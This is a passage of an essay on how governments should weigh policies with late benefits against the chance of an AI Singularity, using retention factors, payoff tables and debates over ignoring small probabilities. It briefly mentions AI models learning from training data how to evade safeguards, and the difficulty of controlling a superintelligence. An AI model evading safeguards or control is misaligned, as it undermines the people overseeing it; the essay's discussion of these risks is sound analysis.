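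How long the change takes also matters. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a series of partial transformations, in which early ones affect who holds power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. Alexander's figures give a 25% chance that more than fifty years will pass between AGI and the century-a-year AI. In that case, a partly transformed world could last longer than most policies. Dickens may be right about what the world will look like after superintelligence has transformed it, but a pension reform could still pay out for decades before then.

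### Russell's three possibilities

Confident lists of extreme futures have a poor record. In 1950, according to UnHerd (2021), Bertrand Russell opened his essay *The Future of Mankind* by predicting that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened. Conventional armies, diplomacy and treaties continued to matter, even in the fields that nuclear weapons changed most. The British National Health Service was two years old at the time, and neglecting it because of Russell's forecast would have been a serious mistake.

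Russell was not being silly, since statesmen seriously discussed radical options between 1944 and 1951. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them describe these discussions. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Russell left out the possibility that several rival states would keep large arsenals for decades and not use them.

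He may also have been nearly right. UnHerd lists deterrence, the difficulty and expense of building an arsenal, and luck among the reasons his prediction failed. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One good outcome can't show that the danger was small, but it does count against the certainty that premise 2 would need to set every retention factor to 0.

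The comparison is limited because the two technologies change the world differently. Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, and the catastrophe Russell feared depended on somebody using them. Critics of the analogy, cited by Hatz, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology that is developed by private companies and hard to detect. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Nuclear powers could leave the old world mostly intact by not using their weapons, but people use AI every day, so restraint by a few governments would not have the same effect. Russell's mistake is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that there are "only two futures", but it gives little support for expecting AI to leave as much of ordinary life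 unchanged as the bomb did.

### What could carry a benefit across

Lizka and Ben_West allow exceptions for effects that somebody has a specific reason to think will last, and the most straightforward case is saving a life. Dickens predicted that ten years after transformative AI, nothing would resemble McDonald's any more than McDonald's resembles medieval food. Michael St Jules replied that most of the same people would still be alive after ten years, unlike after a thousand, and would keep most of the same tastes and values. The benefit of saving a life also doesn't depend on an institution to maintain it. Vasco Grilo calculated that counting only the first ten years would leave 14% of the value of saving someone with seventy years to live, so the rule of thumb greatly undervalues saving a person who is likely to survive the change.

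Even optimists disagree about whether people would survive a Singularity. One commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* wrote that most people in AI safety are resigned to biological humans disappearing after transformative AI, or at least becoming a small minority like the Amish. If the rest become digital minds, it is not obvious whether they would be the same people with longer lives or different people.

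Laws and contracts can outlive their purpose when somebody has an interest in defending them. The US Department of Agriculture has a standing instruction to buy surplus farm products, including meat, so farmers get paid even when shoppers don't want what they produce. Many American dockworkers are paid to stay at home because their union negotiated contracts before machines took over the work. Lizka and Ben_West think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive a Singularity, and they worry that bad rules could last as well as good ones, particularly if AI systems end up enforcing them.

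Ordinary statutes and agencies are fragile even without a Singularity. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, recalls that global health and climate funders were unprepared when, after the 2024 election, the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and undid most of its main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act. A constitutional rule is harder to repeal, because amending a constitution usually takes more than one election victory, but it still needs courts and a government that obeys them. Dickens considers it an open problem even to describe a world after AGI in which current law applies.

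Values built into AI systems are a more speculative possibility. Developers write documents that set out how their models should behave, and they test the models against these documents. They might reuse the documents and tests when training later systems, and today's models also produce training data for their successors. Dickens writes in a separate report that some leading laboratories are receptive to including tests of friendliness towards animals. A single company's document may not last long. A commitment from the developer or a legal requirement would last longer, although new training methods could make either irrelevant. Competition between AI systems may also influence how they treat animals more than their values do.

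A lasting effect can also turn out to be harmful. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which says that no being should have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. Most animal advocates would probably approve of that rule. But if it became permanent, it might forbid modifying farm animals to feel less pain, in which case the retention factor would be negative.

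### Four policies

One commenter offered Clatterbuck a milder version of the original claim, in which transformative AI takes away 50–90% of the expected value of other work. That could still justify moving a lot of money. Clatterbuck replied that one general rule should not simply replace another, since AI might also make some problems worse or raise the stakes of present decisions. In the terms used here, the share of value lost is the credence multiplied by (1 − r). For a policy whose benefits all come after the date in question, a credence of 90% gives a loss of 90% if r is 0 and 50% if r is about 0.44. At a credence of 50%, the loss can't exceed 50% unless r is negative. Whether the milder claim holds therefore depends on the policy and the date.

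The ranges below are illustrations based on rough guesses, and readers can substitute their own. One of these guesses is that a Singularity would have a 10% to 50% chance of ending in extinction.

Alexander's original subject was fertility. If a birth-rate campaign aims to provide enough workers to support pensioners, little of the benefit would remain once machines could do the work. Labour might still be scarce in a tenth of the futures in which people survive, so r is between 0 and 0.1. Philosophers dispute whether the children's own lives count as part of the benefit. If they do, r for children born before the Singularity would be roughly the chance of survival, 0.5 to 0.9, or more if lives became much longer. This estimate doesn't cover children the campaign would have led people to have after the Singularity, because nobody knows what would influence births by then.

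For public debt, r depends on whether governments still borrow, repay and run short of money. Explosive growth could make today's debts trivial, but it could also come with a loss of tax revenue from wages, as in the OBR's scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models output, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income together for 2026 to 2030, under modest, substantial and extreme change. These are the right quantities for a finance ministry to watch, but five years is much too short to show what would happen to a debt target for the 2070s. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. If low debt still helped in up to a third of the surviving futures, r would be between 0 and 0.3.

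The benefit of climate policy can outlast the policy itself, because some of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. A tonne that nobody emitted in 2030 is still absent after a Singularity, even if the law that prevented it is gone. Repealing most of the Inflation Reduction Act ended future subsidies but did not reverse the emissions cuts the Act had already achieved. A cheap way to take carbon out of the air would cancel the benefit, as would wealth so great that warming hardly hurt anyone. Suppose that neither happens quickly in 20–60% of the surviving futures. Multiplying the low figures (0.2 × 0.5) and the high ones (0.6 × 0.9) gives an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. This range applies to emissions avoided before the Singularity, and r would be lower for a law meant to restrain emissions afterwards.

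A law on farm animals has to pass more tests. Farms must still exist, the law must still bind them, and the improvement must be one that would not have happened anyway. St Jules and the essay on factory farms both note that very rich people might pay for better treatment even without a law, because the extra cost would be trivial to them. The essay's 32% leaves a 68% chance that factory farms persist if humans do. Multiplying that by a 90% chance of survival and a 40% chance of passing the other two tests gives about 0.24, close to the 0.25 from Bollard's list. The low end is 0, or slightly negative if the law backfires.

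| Policy | Illustrative retention factor | Value lost at a credence of 50% | Value lost at a credence of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fertility, for the sake of having more workers | 0–0.1 | 45–50% | 81–90% |
| Higher fertility, counting the lives of children already born | 0.5–0.9 | 5–25% | 9–45% |
| Lower public debt | 0–0.3 | 35–50% | 63–90% |
| Emissions avoided before the Singularity | 0.1–0.5 | 25–45% | 45–81% |
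| Farm animal law | 0–0.25 | 38–50% | 68–90% |

The milder claim is about right for three of the rows at a credence of 90%, but too strong for all of them at 50%.

The farm animal row leaves out the possibility that a ban on cruel farming survives into a future with many more farmed animals, which could outweigh everything else in the row. If there were a 1% chance of this and a hundred times as many animals, that alone would add 1 to the retention factor. Harris cares more about abolishing factory farming before transformative AI arrives than about quick welfare gains, partly because the long-run effects could be much larger. Lizka and Ben_West refuse to count such a chance without a concrete reason to expect the effect to be good, because a lasting rule could just as easily make things worse for those animals. To claim the extra 1, a legislator would have to show how the ban would survive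 and why it would still help the animals of that time.

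## Policies that gain value as the credence rises

Every policy in the last table is worth less if a Singularity comes, but other policies are worth more. A government that cut all its near-term work by the same fraction would also cut the policies that become more valuable.

Let N be a policy's value if no Singularity comes in the period that matters, and Y its value if one does. At a credence of c, the policy is worth

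N + c × (Y − N)

A policy's value rises with the credence if Y is larger than N, falls if Y is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Y covers everything the policy does if the Singularity happens, including what it does just before. The retention factor covers only what happens afterwards, so it misses policies that do most of their good just before the Singularity.

### Falling, level and rising

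The Korean pension reform loses value as the credence rises. So does searching for drug candidates by hand, because AI may soon do it much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) gives this second example.

The Seoul official's other option is getting existing benefits to people who are already old. Its value hardly changes as the credence rises, because the money arrives within a year or two.

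Unemployment insurance probably becomes more valuable as the credence in a singularity rises, because many more people would need the payments if AI replaced a large share of office workers within a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that better insurance and portable benefits take years to legislate and put in place, so a government that waited for the layoffs would be too late to help the first people to lose their jobs.

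Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons are a clearer case. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs information, materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. AI can supply much of the information, which leaves the physical steps as the main obstacle. One control is to have DNA synthesis companies check whether customers are ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. Suppose ten people in a decade know enough to try, and screening stops half of them. If AI raises the number to a hundred, the same screening stops fifty attempts instead of five, which makes it ten times as valuable, though it is worth having in either case.

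Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy for screening orders of DNA and related molecules. The policy's extra benefit may not last through a Singularity, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and more flexible, and a laboratory that could make its own DNA would place no orders to screen. Most of the extra benefit would then come in the years when AI can already teach biology well but laboratories still get their DNA from suppliers.

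### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper to argue against an "all or nothing" view that they find common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, misaligned AI would make other work pointless, and aligned AI would solve the remaining problems anyway. Clatterbuck examined both claims. If both were true, a higher credence in a Singularity would raise the value of alignment research and lower the value of nearly everything else.

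They object that some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If trends in AI continued until AI research effort matched the human total, AI effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. They think this growth would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what that would do to governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Technology accelerates, but people still think at the same speed and parliaments keep roughly the same calendar.

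MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare now for any problem that arises before AI can help with it, such as new biological weapons or a seizure of power. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power because the group would control it.

They would also act now on opportunities that close early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever country built superintelligence first would no longer have a reason to share.

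Their remaining reason for acting early is that work done now can change when AI's help arrives and who gets it. When they wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the procurement rules takes time, and a few months' delay could matter a great deal in a decade like the one they describe.

They see limited value in preparing now for other problems, such as nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences, because these would probably come late, when better AI could help. By the same criteria, a gap in the pension fund in 2065 can wait if a Singularity is coming, because it arises late and a parliament could still raise contributions in 2040. Work on unemployment insurance needs to start now because the legislation takes years.

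The criteria only work if someone can predict the order in which the problems will appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the major developments in their imagined decade were nowhere near foreseeable in 1925. They also rely on early agreements lasting, and cite the last significant international agreement on outer space, which has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. No Singularity occurred in that time, so the agreement is weak evidence about what would last through one.

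*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, by Leicht, is more sceptical of writing rules for superintelligence in advance. Too little is known about such systems, and Leicht thinks most of the specific proposals so far have turned out not to apply. Leicht would work instead on jobs, fair access to AI between countries, and governments' understanding of the technology. Mass unemployment or a war over access to AI could leave politicians unable to make good decisions about superintelligence when they need to. Ordinary policy work that helps prevent such crises therefore has a second, indirect benefit, which grows with the credence in a singularity. The argument assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and Leicht says it does not suit anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion.

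### Institutions that serve many goals

Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, extends this idea in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), arguing that almost every policy goal depends on wiser and more capable institutions. A government that can respond quickly when AI finds a new weakness in computer networks is also more likely to run clinical trials efficiently and approve power lines on time. If so, N and Y are both positive, and Y is probably larger because the decisions become harder and more frequent.

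One of Watney's examples is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that assesses AI models. He estimates that about $84 million a year would let it carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI plan. He sees essentially no downside to funding it in any future. He compares this kind of spending to buying a fire extinguisher, which makes sense even for people who don't expect their house to burn down.

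He also gives a good example of why governments should not write too much technical detail into law. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers generally thought developers should include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same material can teach a model how to evade safeguards. A legislature that had required developers to include it would now have to repeal the law.

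The case for capable institutions does not need a high credence. In *Radical Optionality*, which Watney quotes, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock assume only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. Better government would be worth pursuing even without AI. However, the argument for it supports nearly every goal, so it does not help much in choosing between them. A higher credence makes the work more urgent, because institutions take a long time to build. Watney notes that governments had about 25 years to build the treaties and agencies of the nuclear era, and he expects them to have far less time for AI. More capable institutions can also do harm, since an efficient, automated bureaucracy that helps a good government would also help the power-seekers whom MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

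### If AI turns out to be normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against planning around superintelligence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the industrial revolution did, but to take decades to change how people work. Narayanan has since added, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from AI improving itself. The framework is therefore close to a policy guide for the no-Singularity scenario.

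Their central worry is that a defence against one future can cause harm in the other. For example, licensing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, because officials would have fewer places to watch. If AI is normal, the policy would mainly give those companies more power and make everyone depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then expose thousands of products at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

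The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives a historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption to hide. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the harm would have been very large, and few people at the time could have estimated it.

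Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would fund research on how attackers use AI, require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and help hospitals and power grids defend their computers. Several of these measures also reduce uncertainty about how dangerous AI is. They also favour screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, because these work whether or not an attacker used AI.

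They call most of these measures "no regret" policies, but admit that some resilience measures are not. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would spread the means of defence and reduce the dominance of a few companies, but it might make a superintelligence harder to control. For that policy, N could be positive and Y strongly negative.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the ones in these sections. They argue that we have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate the risk, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. They also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

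The first objection is a good reason to distrust an exact credence, but a government has to judge the danger even if it never names a number. If it declines to license AI companies, it is acting as if the danger were below some level. The objection about freedom, however, would still apply if everyone agreed on the numbers.

People who expect a Singularity soon reply that the case for resilience underestimates what AI will be able to do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. The group thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious users, such as hospitals choosing official sepsis-prediction software. One study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting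 for their institutions. The users who matter most in the group's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company doesn't need anyone's approval to use its newest model for research.

The group particularly objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority and to putting off preparation until a risk is immediate. If self-improvement takes months, there may not be enough time between clear evidence and disaster to pass a law. But a high credence doesn't always lead to drastic measures. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences matter even more if AI is abnormal.

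### A strict rule and a resilience measure

Much of this dispute depends on the credence, as an invented example shows. A strict rule, such as requiring a licence for every powerful model, is worth +100 units if a Singularity comes and −20 if it doesn't, because the rule then blocks useful products without any benefit. A resilience measure, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, is worth +30 if a Singularity comes and +10 if it doesn't.

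| Credence in a Singularity | Strict rule | Resilience measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −14 | 11 | Resilience |
| 10% | −8 | 12 | Resilience |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | Resilience |
| 30% | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | Strict rule |
| 90% | 88 | 28 | Strict rule |

The strict rule is worth 120c − 20, so it is better than doing nothing above a credence of about 17%. The resilience measure is worth 10 + 20c, and the two are equal at 30%. Between 17% and 30%, the strict rule does more good than harm but less good than the resilience measure, so its advocates and opponents can both make truthful arguments.

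A minister can use the table without an exact credence. Being sure that the chance is above 50%, or sure that it is below 10%, is enough to choose. But the payoffs matter just as much. If the rule did 60 units of harm without a Singularity instead of 20, it would need a credence of 37.5% to beat doing nothing and 50% to beat the resilience measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that such costs are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. If easy evasion by companies cut the rule's value with a Singularity to +30, it would never be the better choice.

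Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most advanced models. He suspected that AI would soon make biological and computer attacks easier, but was not confident enough to support a costly law. He promised to change his position if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, which he decided could do this, and a year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53. The two bills differed, so his higher credence may not be the whole explanation.

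Ball is cautious because regulation is hard to undo. SB 1047 would have written a computing power threshold into law, and he says the threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

Waiting can therefore be valuable if the evidence arrives in time. At a credence of 20%, imposing the strict rule now is worth 4 units. If the minister could wait until it was clear whether a Singularity was coming, the rule would apply only in the futures where it is worth +100, for an average of 20 units. Even if the delay halved the rule's benefit, the average would be 10. The minister could also take the resilience measure immediately and keep the rule in reserve. The AI Futures Project objects that if a Singularity started fast enough, a late rule would be worth almost nothing, so waiting would amount to never imposing it.

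### Policies that change the probability itself

A pensions minister can safely treat the credence as fixed, but AI policy can change the probability or the date.

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, it listed five things that AI legislation should include and steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One step was to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

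Any delay to a Singularity makes policies with late benefits more valuable. With an even chance of a Singularity by 2050 and a constant hazard, the ministry's late reform was worth 11.2 units. A delay of three days would add less than 0.01. The scenario *AI 2040*, a continuation of *AI 2027*, proposes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. If such an agreement prevented any Singularity before 2040 and the hazard then returned to its old level, the late reform would be worth about 16.3 units.

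But delaying superintelligence might not keep the world recognisable. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, which finds the plan's economics absurd, real output in the scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. In that world, a pension fund forecast would be useless long before 2040, even if both countries kept the agreement.

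Changing the probability of a Singularity also has its own value, equal to the fall in probability multiplied by how much better the future is without a Singularity than with one. At a credence of 10%, the strict rule in the table is worth −8. If the rule also lowered the chance of a Singularity to 9%, its other effects would be worth −9.2. Someone who thought the future would be 1,000 units better without a Singularity would add 10, for a total of 0.8, while someone who thought it would be 1,000 units worse would subtract 10, for a total of −19.2. They would reach opposite conclusions about the rule even though they agree about the credence and everything the rule does.

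It also isn't always obvious whether policy should hasten a Singularity or delay it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner as one way to make it slower. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left to arrive all at once later. Such a policy would raise the chance of an early Singularity to make the change more manageable.

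A minister considering such a rule needs two forecasts, one with the rule and one without it. Most published forecasts give only one number, and it often isn't clear what they assume governments will do. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is an exception, because it is explicitly conditional on no substantial slowdown.

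## Whether a 5 to 10 per cent scenario is small enough to ignore

A forecaster who gives a 90–95% chance of a Singularity before 2100 gives a 5–10% chance that there won't be one. Premise 3 of the argument against late-benefit policies is that this possibility is too unlikely to deserve attention.

### Unlikely, lightly weighted or ignored

People can think a scenario improbable without deciding anything. When they do decide, they can weight the scenario by its probability, as in an expected value calculation, or ignore it as if its probability were zero.

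At a 5% chance of no Singularity, proportional weight makes the ministry's late reform worth 2 of its 40 units, and ignoring the scenario makes it worth nothing. The early reform, worth 10 units, is better either way. But if the only alternative were worth 1 unit, proportional weight would favour the late reform. Someone who has only compared late projects with good early ones may therefore mistake a reason to rank the scenario low for a reason to ignore it.

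Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten takes both attitudes toward an ordinary 2100. Spending few "brain cycles" on that scenario fits with weighting it by its probability, but calling it a mistake to think about that year "at all" gives the scenario no weight.

### Why a busy person might ignore it

Thinking about a scenario takes the same time however unlikely the scenario is. Suppose a proper study of late policies would displace 1 unit of a ministry's other work and would improve its decisions by 10 units if no Singularity came. At a 5% chance of no Singularity, the study brings an expected 0.5 units and isn't worth doing. At 10% it breaks even. If the study could improve decisions by 100 units, it would break even at 1%.

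People with limited attention can therefore be justified in ignoring a 5% scenario. The probability below which this makes sense is the effort of thinking about the scenario divided by what that thinking could gain, so it depends on who is deciding. A psychiatrist with a blog would have to learn demography from scratch and could change very little, whereas a pension ministry already employs actuaries and can change the law.

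Alexander's other reason is that AI well short of a Singularity would probably still transform work and medicine enough to make a forecast for 2100 unreliable. If so, 5–10% is too high a weight for a policy that matters only if there is no Singularity and the century is otherwise ordinary. If the chance of no Singularity is 10%, but lesser technology would solve the policy's problem in half of those futures, the policy has a 5% chance of mattering.

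The reduction may be smaller than that, though. If no Singularity has come by 2100, a likely explanation is that AI ran into limits, which would have held back the lesser changes too. A policy can also still be useful when the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. If medicine added ten healthy years to everyone's life, people could retire later, which would help a pension fund, or the fund could end up paying each of them for ten more years.

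### How small philosophers mean

Some philosophers defend treating small probabilities as zero. The idea comes from a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4), and there is no limit to the length, so the expected value is infinite. Yet the player wins $4 or less three times in four, and nobody sensible would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli suggested neglecting the cases with very small probabilities.

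The French naturalist Buffon tried to work out how small a chance must be before people can ignore it. In his 1777 essay (translated into English by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*), he looked for a danger that reasonable people disregard. Mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would survive another day. A healthy man of that age does not worry about dying before tomorrow, so Buffon concluded that everyone should treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. Under this rule, only the first thirteen flips of the coin game count, and the game is worth about $13.

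Daniel Bernoulli replied in a letter that the tables include people who are already ill and have good reason to be afraid. He thought Buffon's principle led to a figure closer to 1 in 100,000. The Marquis de Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 (Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

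The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He uses the examples of the coin game and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an absurdly large reward by magic. However small the chance that the stranger is honest, a large enough promise makes paying look worthwhile. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value would very probably end up poor for no good reason, and that they should first set very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes. He suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he allows that reasonable people may choose different ones.

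| Source of the threshold | Chance small enough to ignore | How many times larger 5–10% is |
|---|---|---|
| Pruss, as an upper limit | Below 1 in 100 | More than 5–10 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 500–1,000 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About 7,200–14,500 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 100–200 trillion |

The first row comes from Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, who sympathises with Monton's approach and assumes that the threshold is below 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, which most people think is reason enough to wear a seat belt. A 56-year-old man with a 5% chance of dying before tomorrow would probably be in hospital.

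Buffon also considered an objection that matters for governments. If a friend leaves a large sum of money with us, we write a note about it the same day, as if we might die suddenly. Buffon replied that we do this out of honesty towards the owner and for the owner's peace of mind, and that people often do more for others than for themselves. A state pension fund holds other people's money for forty years, so even Buffon's tolerance for small personal risks would not excuse its managers from preparing for an unlikely future in which the owners ask for their money back.

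Writers on AI risk have their own reason to reject a threshold as high as 10%. Critics sometimes compare worry about an AI catastrophe to paying Pascal's mugger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the comparison irrelevant because the probabilities people claim for disaster are "very far from tiny". *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, gives the same answer and cites Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Anyone who relies on this answer can't also dismiss a 10% chance of an ordinary century as too small. They can still say that extinction matters more than pensions, but proportional weight already takes those stakes into account.

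### Why the threshold is hard to defend even for tiny chances

The best-known objection to ignoring small probabilities is that a probability can be made as small as one likes by describing the outcome in more detail. Pruss imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random from −1 up to some enormous number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result has a tiny probability, so a player who treats every tiny probability as zero ignores every possible payoff. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that views that ignore small probabilities inescapably depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

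If we divide a 5% chance of an ordinary 2100, without a Singularity, into a thousand equally likely versions with different populations and prime ministers, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and Buffon's rule would discard them all. But the rule would also discard every version of the Singularity if we divided its 95% chance into ten thousand equally likely versions, which would leave the minister with no future to plan for.

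Kosonen discusses a repair that ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. This avoids the problem of slicing but has another problem. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) argues that people who set small probabilities to zero can be led through a series of trades that each look sensible but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen's thesis illustrates this with a closely related view, on which people ignore whatever they know won't happen. Someone holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for guessing at least five numbers, and thinks a ticket that pays a great prize for guessing all seven is worthless. If the first five guesses turned out to be right, the great prize would seem possible and they would gladly swap. They foresee this and don't want to end up with the ticket they now think is worthless, so they pay to rule out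 the swap, although they could have kept their own ticket for free.

A government that ignored the no-Singularity scenario would face a similar reversal. Alexander gives even odds that the world will still be recognisable in 2050. If it is, the chance of reaching 2100 without a Singularity would roughly double, to 10–20%. A minister who had scrapped a pension reform because a 5–10% chance seemed negligible would then want it back, having lost twenty-four years of contributions. Weighting the scenario by its probability would not prevent that regret, but the minister would at least have considered it in advance.

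Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh small chances of large benefits has a serious defect. Reckless theories give up a sure benefit for a minute chance of a vast one, while timid theories refuse even a slight drop in probability for any gain, however great. A theory that avoids both must accept inconsistent rankings, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. So Monton may still be right about the mugger. But a minister doesn't need to settle the matter at 5–10%, because preparing for an event with that probability doesn't require recklessness.

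A more modest defence of rounding down appeals to poor evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too imprecise to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, so we sometimes have good reason to call their probability zero. The evidence about 2100 is certainly imprecise. But if it can't distinguish 5 per cent from zero, it probably can't distinguish 5 per cent from 15 per cent either, so it supports rounding down no more than rounding up.

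### How much larger the late benefit has to be

Weighting scenarios by their probability can still be a harsh test for slow projects. Some animal welfare advocates argued in 2026 that slow projects can pass it even if AI is likely to change almost everything soon. They reasoned that few people put the chance that nothing very significant changes within ten years below 10%, so a slow project should still be chosen if it is worth more than five times as much as a quick one.

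A factor of five is too low for that probability. As with the ministry's reforms, if the chance of no great change is 10%, the slow project has to be worth ten times as much as a safe quick one, and if the chance is 5%, twenty times as much. Five would be correct if the chance were 20%. It would also be correct at 10% if the quick project had only a 50% chance of succeeding, or if about 11% of the slow project's benefit survived the change (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2).

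"Worth" must also mean the same thing for both projects. Slow work depends on donors, stable politics and working institutions for many years. If a project needs five such conditions for fifteen years, and each has a 97% chance of holding in any one year, the chance that all five last is about 10%. Assuming the risks of losing these conditions are independent of AI, the factor needed is a hundred rather than ten, unless the analyst has already included those risks in the project's value.

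Many people will hesitate over a project that is 95% likely to achieve nothing, even when it has the higher expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows for this hesitation. A simple version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, squares the chance of a gain before multiplying it by the gain. A 10% chance then counts as 1% and a 5% chance as 0.25%, which is far less than proportional weight but still more than zero. The slow project therefore has to be worth 100 or 400 times as much as a certain one.

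Kosonen points out that the usual reply to such caution, that someone who takes many gambles will end up close to the average, depends on which gambles come up. Late policies are a bad case because they all depend on the same event, so a government can't make them safer by having more of them. If twenty independent projects each had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 36% chance that all of them failed. If they all depended on the same Singularity not happening, the chance would be 95%.

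A government that cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes, rather than wasted effort, has reason to give a future without a Singularity more weight than its probability alone would suggest. In that future, some people may have nothing but a pension to live on in 2070, whereas a pension will hardly matter if a Singularity makes everyone rich.

### Doubt about the forecast itself

All these calculations take the 5–10% as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an extreme probability deserves suspicion. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance that it happens if their argument is sound. The argument may not be sound, so the full probability is

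P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

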